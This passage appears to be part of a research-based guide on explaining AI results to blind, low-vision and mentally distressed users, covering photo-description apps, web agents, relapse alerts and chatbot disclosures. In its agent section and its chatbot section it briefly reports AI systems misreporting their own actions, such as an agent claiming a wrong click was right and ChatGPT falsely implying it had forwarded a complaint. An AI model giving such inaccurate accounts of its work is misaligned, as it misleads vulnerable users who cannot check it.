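| Barcode | Scan a tin, then see whether the AI also describes it as beans | Covers only what the product database holds, so not the use-by date |
| Trying it out | Ring the phone extension that the app read out; a school counsellor's line answered | Unsafe when a wrong guess does harm, as with pills |
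| More photos | Take three or four from different angles and believe "bottle" if it comes up three times | The same model can repeat the same mistake |
| Another app | One app described a clock and another a hat | Doesn't show which is right |
| A sighted person | Call a volunteer about money or a document | Someone has to be free, and they see private information |

A check is most useful when it wouldn't fail for the same reason as the AI. The barcode and the phone call meet this condition, but a second app may not, because different apps can run on the same model. Be My AI, a popular app for describing photos, used OpenAI's GPT-4 when Alharbi and colleagues did their interviews, so anyone who checked it against the paid version of ChatGPT may have been using the same model both times.

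People don't check everything an AI system tells them, and it wouldn't be practical to. Adnin and Das's participants agreed that it was unsafe to rely entirely on AI for decisions about money or medicine. Yet several thought that chatbots were right at least 90% of the time, and one said 99.999%. Another saw no need to check facts when a tool cited its sources, although a cited source may not support the answer. Even the more sceptical participants tended to trust photo descriptions, partly because these were detailed and partly because asking a sighted person would have made them less independent.

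For *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people and found that AI tools were starting to replace requests such as asking a relative to read a label. This independence is valuable, but it removes a safeguard, because a relative who reads the label may also notice that it is the wrong bottle.

### Blaming the photo

Many blind users blame themselves when an AI system gives a wrong answer. All of Adnin and Das's participants first suspected the photo when Be My AI wrongly described an image the researchers had supplied. The app had swapped the objects in a man's left and right hands, and one participant wondered whether the picture had flipped during the upload, which it hadn't. Another participant said of bad chatbot answers, "I gave it a bad prompt. It's my fault." Sakib and colleagues heard similar remarks about lighting and distance,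 and argue that this self-blame protects the model from scrutiny.

When an AI system misidentifies something, it is often reasonable to suspect a bad photo. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four AI models on 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model was accurate for 98% of the photos without quality problems but only 75% of those with problems such as blur, rotation or bad framing. All four models failed on some photos in which sighted people could recognise the products. An error on a bad photo can therefore also reflect a weakness in the model, since developers could train models on more pictures like these.

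The user needs to know whether the photo is bad or the app doesn't recognise the product. A message such as "The right side of the label is outside the photo, so move the phone to the right" helps them correct the photo, while "The photo is clear, but I don't recognise this product" lets them know to stop retaking it and try the barcode. Participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study complained that Seeing AI announced which edges of a page were visible but left them to work out which way to move, and how far.

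They disagreed about confidence scores. One, whose app had described a cat as a rattlesnake, thought "10% rattlesnake" would at least have shown that the description was a guess. Another objected that an app can't measure its own accuracy because it has only its own measurements to work from. A third wanted to hear which part of a document was doubtful. This last idea is the most practical, because Ana can't tell from a single score for a whole letter whether the doubt concerns the letterhead or the deadline.

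### Comparing several descriptions

Comparing descriptions from several apps takes time, and a screen-reader user has to remember each one while listening to the next. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a system that does the comparison for the user. It has three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each describe the same image three times. It then presents the nine descriptions in three ways, which might look like this if Ana photographed her decision letter.

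| Format | What Ana might hear |
|---|---|
| List | All nine descriptions, one after another |
| Combined description | "The last day to call is 28 March (7 of 9) or 23 March (2 of 9)." |
| Summary of differences | "All the models agree that you get 22 hours. They disagree about the last day to call. Only one mentions a phone number." |

Another model makes the second and third formats by breaking the descriptions into single facts, grouping the facts about the same thing and joining conflicting ones with "or". This model can also make mistakes, so the original descriptions should stay available.

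Fifteen blind or low-vision people tested the system on nine images chosen to be difficult, including maps, charts, poor photos and images that raised questions of taste. Each person got a single description for each of three images, the list for another three, and the combined description with the summary for the remaining three. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed false, speculative or a matter of opinion.

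| | Single description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims flagged | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| False or speculative claims, rightly flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly flagged as false or speculative | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Chen and colleagues report that people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the combined formats as with a single description. That figure compares all flags, 118 against 24, including mistaken ones. Correct flags alone also rose about fivefold, from 18 to 91. Mistaken flags fell from 21% of the total to 11%, so people weren't just becoming suspicious of everything.

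However, nine descriptions contain more claims than a single description, and probably more errors, so some of the increase may be because there were more errors to find. The counts don't measure what share of the errors people caught. A fairer test would plant the same errors in each format and count how many of them people missed.

The effect on trust in correct claims is also unclear, because participants rated the reliability of each image's description as a whole rather than each claim. A lower rating makes sense for difficult images with many errors. Ideally, though, people would lose trust only in the wrong claims, and this didn't always happen. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it, even though the others had not contradicted it. With an easy image, differences like this could make people doubt a correct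 description.

The more serious weakness is that all the models can make the same error. Participants relied on inconsistency for 112 of their 118 flags in the combined formats, so they had little other basis for spotting errors when the models agreed. One said she felt "pretty secure" about anything in the list of agreements. If three models each misread one label in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would misread the same label only once in a thousand. But if a crease in the label causes the mistakes, all three could be wrong once in ten. The photos on which all four of Garg and colleagues' models failed suggest that failures cluster in this way. Three answers from the same model are even less independent, so "9 of 9" doesn't mean that nine independent answers agree.

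Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred seeing variations over a single description, and 11 ranked the summary of differences first. The format works well for finding doubtful points quickly. For a deadline or a medicine dose, agreement between models shouldn't replace a check that doesn't use AI, such as phoning Sam.

### Asking a decision system questions

When an AI system uses a person's record to make a decision, the person can usually get the record in a form they can read, but they also need a way to question what the system did with it. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) built an early system for this, described in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. If it ran on Ana's care tool, it would work as follows.

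1. Ana types, "What if I needed help with dressing?"
2. A language model translates her question into a query made up of permitted operations, such as selecting a record, changing an entry, getting a prediction or listing the most important inputs.
3. The software selects Ana's record, changes the entry for dressing and runs the care tool, which returns 27.
4. The software puts the number into a prewritten sentence: "If you need help with dressing, the tool gives 27 hours."

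Ana can then ask, "And if I lived alone?" TalkToModel has operations that retrieve the last group of records and the user's last action, so she doesn't have to start again. But it is unclear whether she wants to keep the change to dressing or go back to her record as it stands. The reply should therefore state every change it includes, as in "If you need help with dressing and live alone, ..."

Repeating the question also guards against a mistake in the second step, which would give Ana a true answer to a question she didn't ask. The best language model that Slack and colleagues tested produced exactly the intended query for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset. When questions combined operations in ways its training hadn't covered, it did so for only 24% to 51%. Those models are now very old, and current ones should do much better, but a user still can't notice a misunderstanding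 unless the reply reveals it.

Slack and colleagues used prewritten sentences to keep invented information out of the answers. Many chat assistants instead let a language model write the answers freely. If such an assistant had only Ana's attribution scores, it could take away the −4 and give her "26 hours" as fluently as if it had run the tool. The operator should block any number that didn't come from running the tool. When no permitted operation fits the question, "I can't work that out, but Sam can help" is a better answer than a guess.

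### Does conversation help people find mistakes?

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard of charts. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Everyone used each system to answer five questions about a diabetes model. With unanswered questions counted as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

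This is a large gain, but participants answered the questions by looking things up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions that needed several clicks. The study shows that lay readers can get facts about a model more easily by asking, but not that they notice when the model is wrong.

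*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found that people understood an AI system better and trusted it more with a conversational interface than with a dashboard. But they relied too much on the AI with both, and even more when a large language model powered the conversation.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well people could detect a model's errors. They trained a bike-rental model on too little data so that it would make visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Forty-two people studied the model's charts with help from either a chat assistant or a fixed page of questions and answers. Later, without that help, they answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

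| | Chat assistant | Fixed questions and answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the model | 50% | 47% | 20% |
| Identifying where it went wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change the result. They are too confident, because these data would also fit a ten-percentage-point advantage for the chat assistant. Participants also made little use of the help. Still, an operator with a small budget could reasonably start with a page of fixed answers, which staff and disabled reviewers can check in advance, and a button that reruns the tool.

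Challenging a chatbot isn't a reliable test either. When Be My AI described a dog as a guide dog, one of Adnin and Das's participants told it to prove this. Its reply showed that it had inferred this from the man's white cane, which was useful because the participant could judge that inference. But Alharbi and colleagues report that the same app called another blind user's white cane a "hiking pole" and kept doing so after they questioned it. A system may also change its answer when questioned. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants liked being able to ask "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and be told that it was actually maroon. The second answer may be better, or the system may have changed its answer only because it was questioned. It is safer to start a new chat and ask "What colour is this shirt?", although the same model may repeat its mistake.

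### A short answer first

Long answers are tiring to hear, and people often want the result before the details, but a short answer still has to include any important doubt. "The last day is 28 March, but the print is blurred" is brief enough, whereas "28 March" alone would leave out the reason to check the date.

People also can't ask about things they don't know exist. Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Being Accurate*, had ten blind or low-vision people ask questions about 3D models and build copies in clay. The answers gave them a general impression of the object but not enough to specify a change, because doing so depended on features they hadn't known to ask about. Ana has the same difficulty if a chatbot tells her only that she gets 22 hours. She won't ask about the dressing entry unless she knows the tool used one.

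The first answer should therefore give the result, the number of facts behind it, and a few ready-made questions:

> You get 22 hours a week. The tool used three facts about you. You can choose:
>
> - Hear the three facts
> - Find out what happens if one is wrong
> - Talk to Sam

The options also help people who find typing difficult. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants pointed out that some blind people use communication aids, and that developers of apps for blind people tend to forget these users. Detail should remain easy to reach, since preferences can change. One of Chen and colleagues' participants thought she always wanted short descriptions until she heard what the longer ones contained.

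### When the AI acts

An AI agent carries out a task by clicking, typing and moving between pages. This could spare blind people from having to use many badly designed websites, but it makes errors harder to catch. Sakib and colleagues point out that a sighted person can watch an agent and interrupt it, whereas a blind person may hear nothing until it has finished. Blind people's usual checks, such as taking another photo from a different angle, don't transfer well to tasks like a ten-step booking. Small error rates also add up. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 60% of the time.

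In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) collected 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave to a desktop agent over three weeks. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, succeeded on 52.5% of them. Its successors probably do better, but the kinds of failure are a useful guide to what an agent should report. The failures included acting on the wrong part of the screen, planning badly, losing track of a condition the user had set, and stopping at the wrong time.

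Some problems come from the user's request. In a study reported in *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), four blind or low-vision people gave a web agent 638 commands over a week. Of the tasks that the agent could carry out, 19% lacked necessary details and 13% had several equally good answers. When one person asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours or their better ratings. The agent had followed the instruction, so a check for errors would not have shown that the user had missed the chance to choose.

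Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that looks for such choices. At every step, a model identifies what is unclear about the request and tries to resolve it using the current page and the steps so far. If the answer depends on the user's preference, Morae pauses and offers the options in a form screen readers can use. It also gives spoken feedback on each action. In a study with ten blind or low-vision people, Morae completed more tasks than OpenAI's Operator and a fully automatic agent, and participants made choices that suited them better.

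Suppose Ana asks an agent to request a review of her hours. The agent could report what has changed and stop only when she has something to decide. This would give her more information than "Done" without overwhelming her with a log of every click.

| Step | What Ana hears | Does the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the form | "I found the review form. The last day to send it is 28 March." | No |
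| Reaches a choice | "You can say that your record is wrong or that your needs have changed. Which is it?" | Yes |
| Fills in the form | "I wrote that you need help with dressing. I left your phone number blank." | No, but she can interrupt |
| Is ready to send | "The form says your record is wrong about dressing. You can't change it after sending. Shall I send it?" | Yes |
| Sends the form | "The website shows a receipt number, 4471." | No |

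The agent has to ask before it sends the form because a report afterwards would come too late. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that an agent's actions often change a page before the user can inspect the result. The agent should also ask before it pays, deletes, signs or shares health information. If Ana doesn't answer, it should do nothing. But it shouldn't ask about every click, because she would soon start saying yes without listening.

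The agent should base its reports on the page itself, because it may click the wrong box and still report that it clicked the right one. Better still, Ana can read the completed form with her own screen reader before she agrees, so that her check doesn't depend on the agent. If the website is too inaccessible for that, she could ask Sam to read the form to her over the phone before she sends it.

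Ana should also be able to check the agent's progress at any time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) suggests adding an always visible overview of results to the usual list of actions. Its participants were technology company employees who had already used agents, so the idea needs testing with other people. For Ana, the equivalent would be a keyboard shortcut that reads out what the agent has finished, what it is doing and what it will ask her next.

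When something goes wrong, the agent should identify which step failed and why. Ana would need to respond differently to "I chose the wrong form" than to "Your message didn't say which decision you meant." Without that information, she may blame herself for the agent's mistake.

Some people may prefer an assistant that tells them what to do next and leaves the actions to them. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) describes AskEase, which works this way for screen-reader users. One participant compared its steps with their own knowledge and sometimes changed the order. Following directions is slower than handing over the whole task, but the user hears the result of each step before taking the next.

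## Explaining AI to people with mental health conditions

People with mental health conditions can have changes in attention, memory and motivation within days. Someone who understood an AI system when they signed up may therefore be unable to understand its result when it arrives, and in a crisis they may see the result as a final judgement.

*The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) brings together clinical research on how distress affects the way people take in information. People in distress tend to see more threats, to read neutral information as negative or as being about themselves, and to jump to conclusions. They find it harder to reflect on new information and easier to accept it as fact, especially if it seems to come from an authority. They could easily accept a risk score from a clinic's computer in this way.

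### A prediction about someone and a chatbot they talk to

A predictive model estimates something about a patient, such as their risk of relapse, from records, questionnaires or phone sensors. Clinicians usually expect to see the result first, but Benda, Desai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* that patients may see a risk score before anyone has discussed it with them, because US law gives them prompt access to their electronic health information. A support chatbot may involve no clinician. The person starts the conversation, often when already distressed, and the only explanation they get is what the company wrote in advance.

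| When | Predictive model | Support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | A clinician explains what data the model uses, who sees the result, how often it is wrong and what staff may do about it | The opening screen says that this is a program, what it can't do, who can read the messages and what happens in an emergency |
| At a difficult moment | A clinician the person knows gives the result, the doubt about it and the next step | A short reminder appears when the conversation turns to diagnosis, medicine or danger |
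| Afterwards | The clinician explains how to dispute the result and whether it stays on the record | A member of staff answers reports of harmful replies |

People can make some choices about explanations in advance, while they are well. Mental health services already use advance directives, documents in which people say how they want to be treated in a crisis. Pendse and colleagues suggest something similar for chatbots, and the same approach would suit risk scores. A patient could say who should contact them, whether they want to hear numbers, and who else may know. The explanation itself should make one point at a time and stay available, so that someone who can't concentrate can come back to it.

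### What people say they want to know

Benda and colleagues surveyed 500 US adults through an online panel in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. The sample matched the US population on age, race and gender, but it was not a sample of patients. At some time, 215 (43%) had been told they had a mental illness, 271 had not, and 14 preferred not to answer.

About 95% of survey respondents thought it important to know when AI had played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment, and 90% wanted to know even if the role was small. About four in five said it was very important that people can understand which of their own risk factors for depression an AI uses, the strongest support for any value in the survey. In written comments, respondents most often raised privacy, accuracy and human connection.

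Most respondents would also be uncomfortable receiving a diagnosis from a program that couldn't explain how it reached it. This was true of 76.6% if the program was right 90% of the time, and 57.8% if it was right 98% of the time. Benda and colleagues conclude that patients value explanations even when AI is highly accurate. But the survey didn't ask about an equally accurate program that could explain itself, so it can't show how much of the discomfort an explanation would remove. Many people may simply not want to hear a diagnosis from a machine. In a question that didn't mention explanations, only 24.6% were comfortable with AI telling someone that they have clinical depression.

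*Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients* (Reading Turchioe, Desai and colleagues, 2024) divided the same respondents by whether they had a history of mental illness.

| | History of mental illness | No history |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding one's own risk factors is very important | 86% | 81% |
| Uncomfortable with an unexplained diagnosis that is 98% accurate | 58% | 57% |
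| Uncomfortable with AI diagnosing depression | 71% | 63% |

People's current mental health made more difference to their views on unexplained results. Of the 146 people who rated their mental health fair or poor, 49% were uncomfortable with the 98% accurate diagnosis, compared with 60% of those who rated it excellent or very good. The group with fair or poor mental health was also more likely to question a clinician's assessment if it was contradicted by a program whose results couldn't be explained (62% against 47%). Reading Turchioe and colleagues made many comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance. If they are real, people with worse mental health, who most need protection from unexplained results, are also more willing to accept them.

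### Can anyone give the real reasons for a score?

In *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2023) found that researchers in this field rarely say what they mean by "explainable". Ten of the 15 original studies in the review defined the term by the technique used, counting whatever a method such as SHAP produced as the explanation.

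They propose asking whether people can understand the model, which requires both transparency and interpretability. A model is transparent if its inputs, and anything it calculates from them along the way, match how people think about them or have a clinical meaning. "Hours of sleep" would pass, but an unlabelled mixture of 200 phone signals would not. A model is interpretable if it meets at least one of three conditions:

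- Someone can describe how the calculation turns the inputs into the output.
- The model's weights have a clinical meaning.
- Users can change the inputs and see what happens to the output.

Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, meets all three. Joyce and colleagues therefore recommend using complex models to find out which inputs matter, then building a simple model from those inputs and testing it on new patients.

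Joyce and colleagues argue that psychiatry especially needs understandable models because symptoms and diagnoses are linked only by probabilities. This makes it easy to confuse the probability of a symptom given a diagnosis with the probability of the diagnosis given the symptom. The same confusion can arise with predictions. Suppose an app flags 80% of the people who will relapse in the next four weeks and wrongly flags 10% of those who won't. If 20 of its 1,000 users relapse, it flags 16 of them and 98 of the others. Only 16 of the 114 people flagged relapse, or about 14 in 100. Yet someone who gets an alert and hears that the app "catches 80% of relapses" may well think that their own risk is 80%. Joyce and colleagues suggest presenting such results as counts of people.

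Their proposal is mainly about what clinicians can understand. Lay readers may still struggle with a simple model, as they did in Xuan and colleagues' experiment.

In *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022) make a more basic objection. They argue that explanations produced after the fact can't provide the reasons for an individual prediction, because nobody can reliably tell whether they describe this patient's case or the model's general behaviour. Mistakes are also harder to spot in psychiatry. A doctor can see that a heat map for a collapsed lung is wrong if it highlights the shoulder. But when the explanation for a high suicide risk is "history of suicidality", no scan or test can confirm that this history matters to how the patient is now.

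A simple model's weights show how it calculates a person's risk, so nobody has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. But even a perfect account of the calculation doesn't explain why a particular person is at risk. For example, a past suicide attempt may predict risk well across thousands of patients but have little to do with how one of them feels today.

McCradden and colleagues would base informed consent on telling the patient how researchers evaluated the AI system and how its prediction affects the clinician's recommendation. Similarly, doctors prescribe psychiatric drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they help. This information is a sound basis for deciding whether to rely on the system, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the patient's record. The clinician should therefore also list the facts that the system used, without presenting them as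 causes. For example, the clinician could say "The tool used a hospital stay in 2019", which the patient can check, rather than "You are at risk because of your hospital stay", which they can't.

Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, propose using a language model to combine SHAP or LIME scores with clinical guidelines and write explanations for clinicians and patients. They describe a design but report no test with patients. This approach would make the explanations more fluent without answering McCradden and colleagues' objection, and language models sometimes replace the real reasons for a model's output with more plausible ones.

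Low scores need explaining too. McCradden and colleagues imagine a patient who comes to a psychiatric emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts. Because of an old diagnosis in the record, a model rates their need as low, and staff send the patient back to their usual clinic. The patient may conclude that their distress isn't real. The clinician should say that the score can be wrong and that the patient's own account counts as evidence.

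### Telling someone about a relapse alert

*Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* (Eisner, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 58 people with psychosis across six areas of the UK. Researchers asked them about a planned system that would predict relapse from phone questionnaires and sensor data, such as location and movement. The algorithm was still in development, so participants were imagining how they would react.

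Some participants feared that a false alarm could make them ill, because they would start expecting a relapse. One wanted any bad news to come "through a person". Others would welcome an alert as a reason to pay more attention to their mental health, even if it might be wrong. Participants also worried that the system could miss a relapse and give them a false sense of security. They wanted to know from the start that the system makes mistakes, and what staff would do about them.

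Many of the participants' fears were about what staff would do with an alert. They mentioned higher doses of medication and being sectioned (detained in hospital under mental health law). Those who trusted their clinical team worried less about errors, while one who had experienced forced treatment thought an alert could "incriminate" them. Participants also pointed out innocent reasons for unusual data, such as exercise raising the heart rate. Most wanted a clinician to contact them and ask about the data.

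In *Requirements and Concerns of Individuals Remitted From Depression*, people who had recovered from depression similarly wanted an app to offer personal coping tips when they were getting worse, and thought its feedback could start a conversation with their clinician. A doctor discussing heart failure in *Health Care Professionals and Data Scientists’ Perspectives on a Machine Learning System* warned that an alert without an explanation and a recommended next step would cause anxiety.

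In an invented example, Maya has had psychosis and uses the app described above, in which about 14 in 100 alerts precede a relapse. Her nurse, Tom, phones her:

> Hi Maya, it's Tom. Is this a good time to talk? The app sent me an alert, so I'd like to hear how you are. Nobody has decided anything about your care. Last week the app recorded that you slept less than usual and stayed at home more. There could be lots of reasons for that. How was your week? Most people who get an alert like this don't relapse in the next four weeks. The chance of a relapse is higher than usual, though, so I wanted to check. I can give you the numbers if you'd like. We can talk about what usually helps you, or I can call again tomorrow. If you think the alert is wrong, I'll put that in your notes.

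| Choice | Reason | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tom phones, and the app sends Maya nothing | She can ask questions and hear his tone | She finds out later, and it works badly if she doesn't trust him |
| He asks how she is before he mentions the data | Her own account may explain the alert | She may not have noticed that she is getting ill, or may not want to say so |
| He mentions sleep and time at home but doesn't call them causes | She can confirm or correct both | She will probably assume that they set off the alert |
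| He says "most people" and offers the numbers | A percentage could stay in her mind | "Most" could mean 51% or 99% |
| He says that nobody has decided anything | She may be afraid of hospital | It has to be true, and he can't promise that her care won't change |

Before Tom calls, someone who understands the data should run the model again with Maya's usual sleep and time at home. If the alert disappears, those two changes were enough to make the difference. If it doesn't, Tom should tell her that other data also contributed. Several participants in Eisner and colleagues' study wanted a specialist team to review alerts, and one doubted that ordinary clinical staff would know how to interpret them.

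### What a support chatbot should explain

Pendse and colleagues argue that people in distress need more from a chatbot than an account of how it works. Their "reflective interpretability" has three parts. Users should be able to understand how the chatbot produced its answers. They should know what it won't help with and what triggers those limits. The design should also encourage them to think about an answer and decide what it means for them, rather than treat it as an instruction. The third part responds to the danger that users will defer to the chatbot. In one study the paper cites, a user described ChatGPT's advice as "pure science".

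Pendse and colleagues borrow several practices from mental health care. Therapists begin by explaining their role, the limits of confidentiality and what to do if the sessions aren't helping. A chatbot could do the same when it detects that a conversation has turned to mental health. It could also ask regularly which kind of support is working, and the company could have staff investigate complaints and report back. Staff follow-up matters because, in one case they describe, ChatGPT gave a user the false impression that it had reported his complaint to OpenAI.

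Pendse and colleagues make a convincing case that the problem exists, but their proposed solution is untested. A chatbot that waits to explain itself until someone mentions their mental health may do so when they are least able to absorb it. A longer introduction may also drive away people who came because a chatbot was easy to use. Pendse and colleagues warn against showing users the model's written reasoning, since users could feel manipulated if they read a plan to change their beliefs. They suggest evaluating designs with questionnaires about agency and acceptability, but a user could feel in control and still wrongly believe that a nurse is reading the chat.

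*A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) turns the literature into yes-or-no items. Developers should disclose the training data, how the chatbot forms its replies, how accurate it is, which situations it can handle and what it does in an emergency. Haran and colleagues tried the checklist on one chatbot, Woebot, which did well on transparency even though important information was buried deep in its resources. A tick therefore doesn't mean a user would find the information.

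Some of the items also conflict with each other. Under the checklist, developers should prevent misconceptions about what the chatbot can do, but they should also give it a human-like tone and delays that mimic natural conversation, which could make people think they are talking to a person. Haran and colleagues say their work is not a rigorous review, and they didn't test the list with users. Designers can use the list to find omissions, but not to decide what someone in distress should read first.

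For *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026) held a two-day workshop with 13 potential users, who were Asian, Black, and Hispanic or Latino people aged 18 to 24. The participants used chatbots at least weekly, but the researchers didn't recruit them for having a mental health condition.

Participants wanted a chatbot to state its limits at the start. One had asked ChatGPT for help with grief, and it gave a list of therapy techniques and, several messages later, a referral to crisis services. Participants also found that the chatbot made assumptions about their lives. One objected that advice to open up to a friend assumes a culture where people talk easily about mental health. They wanted the chatbot to ask about their background, but few considered what would happen to their answers. One said that what you tell a chatbot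 "just stays there". An explanation therefore has to correct this belief before people start to confide in the chatbot.

An opening screen based on this work might read:

> **If you are in danger now, press the red button to speak to a person. Nobody is watching this chat.** This is a computer program, not a therapist. It can help you put your thoughts into words or plan a difficult conversation. It can't diagnose you or tell you whether to change your medicine. It can be wrong, even when it sounds kind and sure. It doesn't know your family or your culture unless you describe them. You can ignore advice that doesn't fit your life. The company keeps what you write for 30 days, and some of its staff can read it. If you write about suicide, the program will show you phone numbers, but it won't contact anyone for you. To report a bad answer, press Help. A member of staff will reply within two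 days.

The emergency line comes first and stays on the screen because someone in crisis may read nothing else. The text leaves out how the company trained the program, which a general account on another page can cover. It mentions suicide openly so that the phone numbers don't feel like a sudden rejection when they appear later, but some people may avoid the subject once they know what will happen. The details about storage and staff are invented, and a company would have to replace them with what it really does.

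The program can show a shorter reminder when a limit becomes relevant: "This program can't tell you whether to stop your medicine. It can help you write down questions for your doctor." Mentioning something the program can still do makes the limit feel less like a refusal. Pendse and colleagues cite studies in which users felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot's safety measures cut them off.

### No trials found

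A search found no trials that measured comprehension, distress or decisions after people with mental health conditions received an explanation of an AI system. One search can miss studies, but other counts also suggest that such evidence is scarce. Benda and colleagues note that two systematic reviews of predictive AI trials covered 89 articles, none about mental health conditions. Pendse and colleagues cite an analysis that found that fewer than 1% of explainability papers tested their explanations on people.

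Eisner and colleagues explained machine learning to their participants in plain language, using YouTube and Netflix as examples, but they designed the interviews to collect participants' views rather than to test whether participants had understood the explanation.

The closest trial, *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, randomly assigned 803 people to read either an original brain scan report or a version simplified by AI. The simplified version improved understanding, and the researchers also measured anxiety. But the participants were not a group with mental health conditions, about 82% had a degree, and the reports explained a scan rather than an AI system. The drafts for Maya and for the chatbot therefore rest on interviews, a survey, a workshop and reasoning, and nobody has shown that they would help a person on a bad day.

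## Testing whether people understood

After writing Ana's letter, the operator still has to find out whether it works. The usual method is to ask readers whether they found it clear. Their answers are useful, but even if readers rate the letter highly, Ana may still accept 22 hours that she should have questioned.

### Five outcomes to keep apart

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it could look like for Ana |
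|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask whether people liked the explanation | "The letter was friendly and clear" |
| Perceived understanding | Ask people how well they understood | "I know why I get 22 hours" |
| Measured comprehension | Ask questions with right and wrong answers | She says that a correction would bring her 27 hours |
| Reliance | See which outputs people accept when some are right and some are wrong | She questions a result only when it uses a wrong record |
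| Successful action | See whether people do what they needed to do | She reports the mistake to Sam by 28 March |

Ana could do well on any one of these and badly on the others. She might understand the letter but be unable to use the phone, or she might phone in time because her relative told her to, without understanding the letter at all. If the letter began with "Our experts have considered your needs carefully", more readers would probably like it and fewer would look for a mistake.

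Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, showed how little satisfaction can reveal about understanding. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the age at which invented couples and single people should start claiming their state pensions. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group saw only these answers. A second also got useful explanations, and a third also got text that looked like an explanation but only repeated what people already knew. All three groups then did ten new cases without help.

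People rated the empty and useful explanations equally satisfying, but those given useful explanations made significantly smaller errors on the new cases than those given empty ones. Compared with people given no explanation, the group with useful explanations earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy, but the difference in the size of their errors fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

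Researchers can also mistake people's opinions of their own reliance for a measure of it. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about "trust calibration", which normally means how well people's trust matches a system's real performance. The survey asked people whether they thought their trust matched the system's performance, and someone who trusts a bad chatbot completely could honestly say yes. Rehman acknowledges this and doesn't claim to have measured whether anyone's reliance was appropriate. The trust gains that Truss and colleagues found also came from ratings.

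### The illusion of understanding

Psychologists studied this kind of overconfidence long before XAI. Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they know how a device such as a crossbow works until they have to explain it, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP scores produce the same illusion.

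In one online study, 107 people, all required to have a degree, played lenders on a loan website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's prediction of how likely the borrower was to miss a payment. Red or blue shading showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers asked participants five times to rate their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7.

| When people rated their understanding | Average rating |
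|---|---|
| After seeing the predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI worked | 4.61 |
| After predicting the AI's output in eight questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many they got right | 3.64 |

Participants answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The explanations had raised their ratings of their own understanding, but after seeing their results, they rated it lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

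The last drop is only a rough measure of the illusion. For most questions, participants had to choose one of five ranges, such as 41% to 60%, so a near miss counted as wrong. Being told "2 out of 8" is also discouraging, which may itself have lowered the ratings, and Chromik and colleagues had no comparison group that got a low score on something unrelated. But the low scores are hard to reconcile with ratings above the middle of the scale.

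Another 40 people did a slightly shorter version over video with a researcher present. Their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 right after they wrote their explanation, while the online group's barely changed at that point. The supervised group spent about 11 minutes writing and the online group about 7. Asking people to explain something can make them notice gaps in their understanding, but probably only if they make a real effort.

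### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

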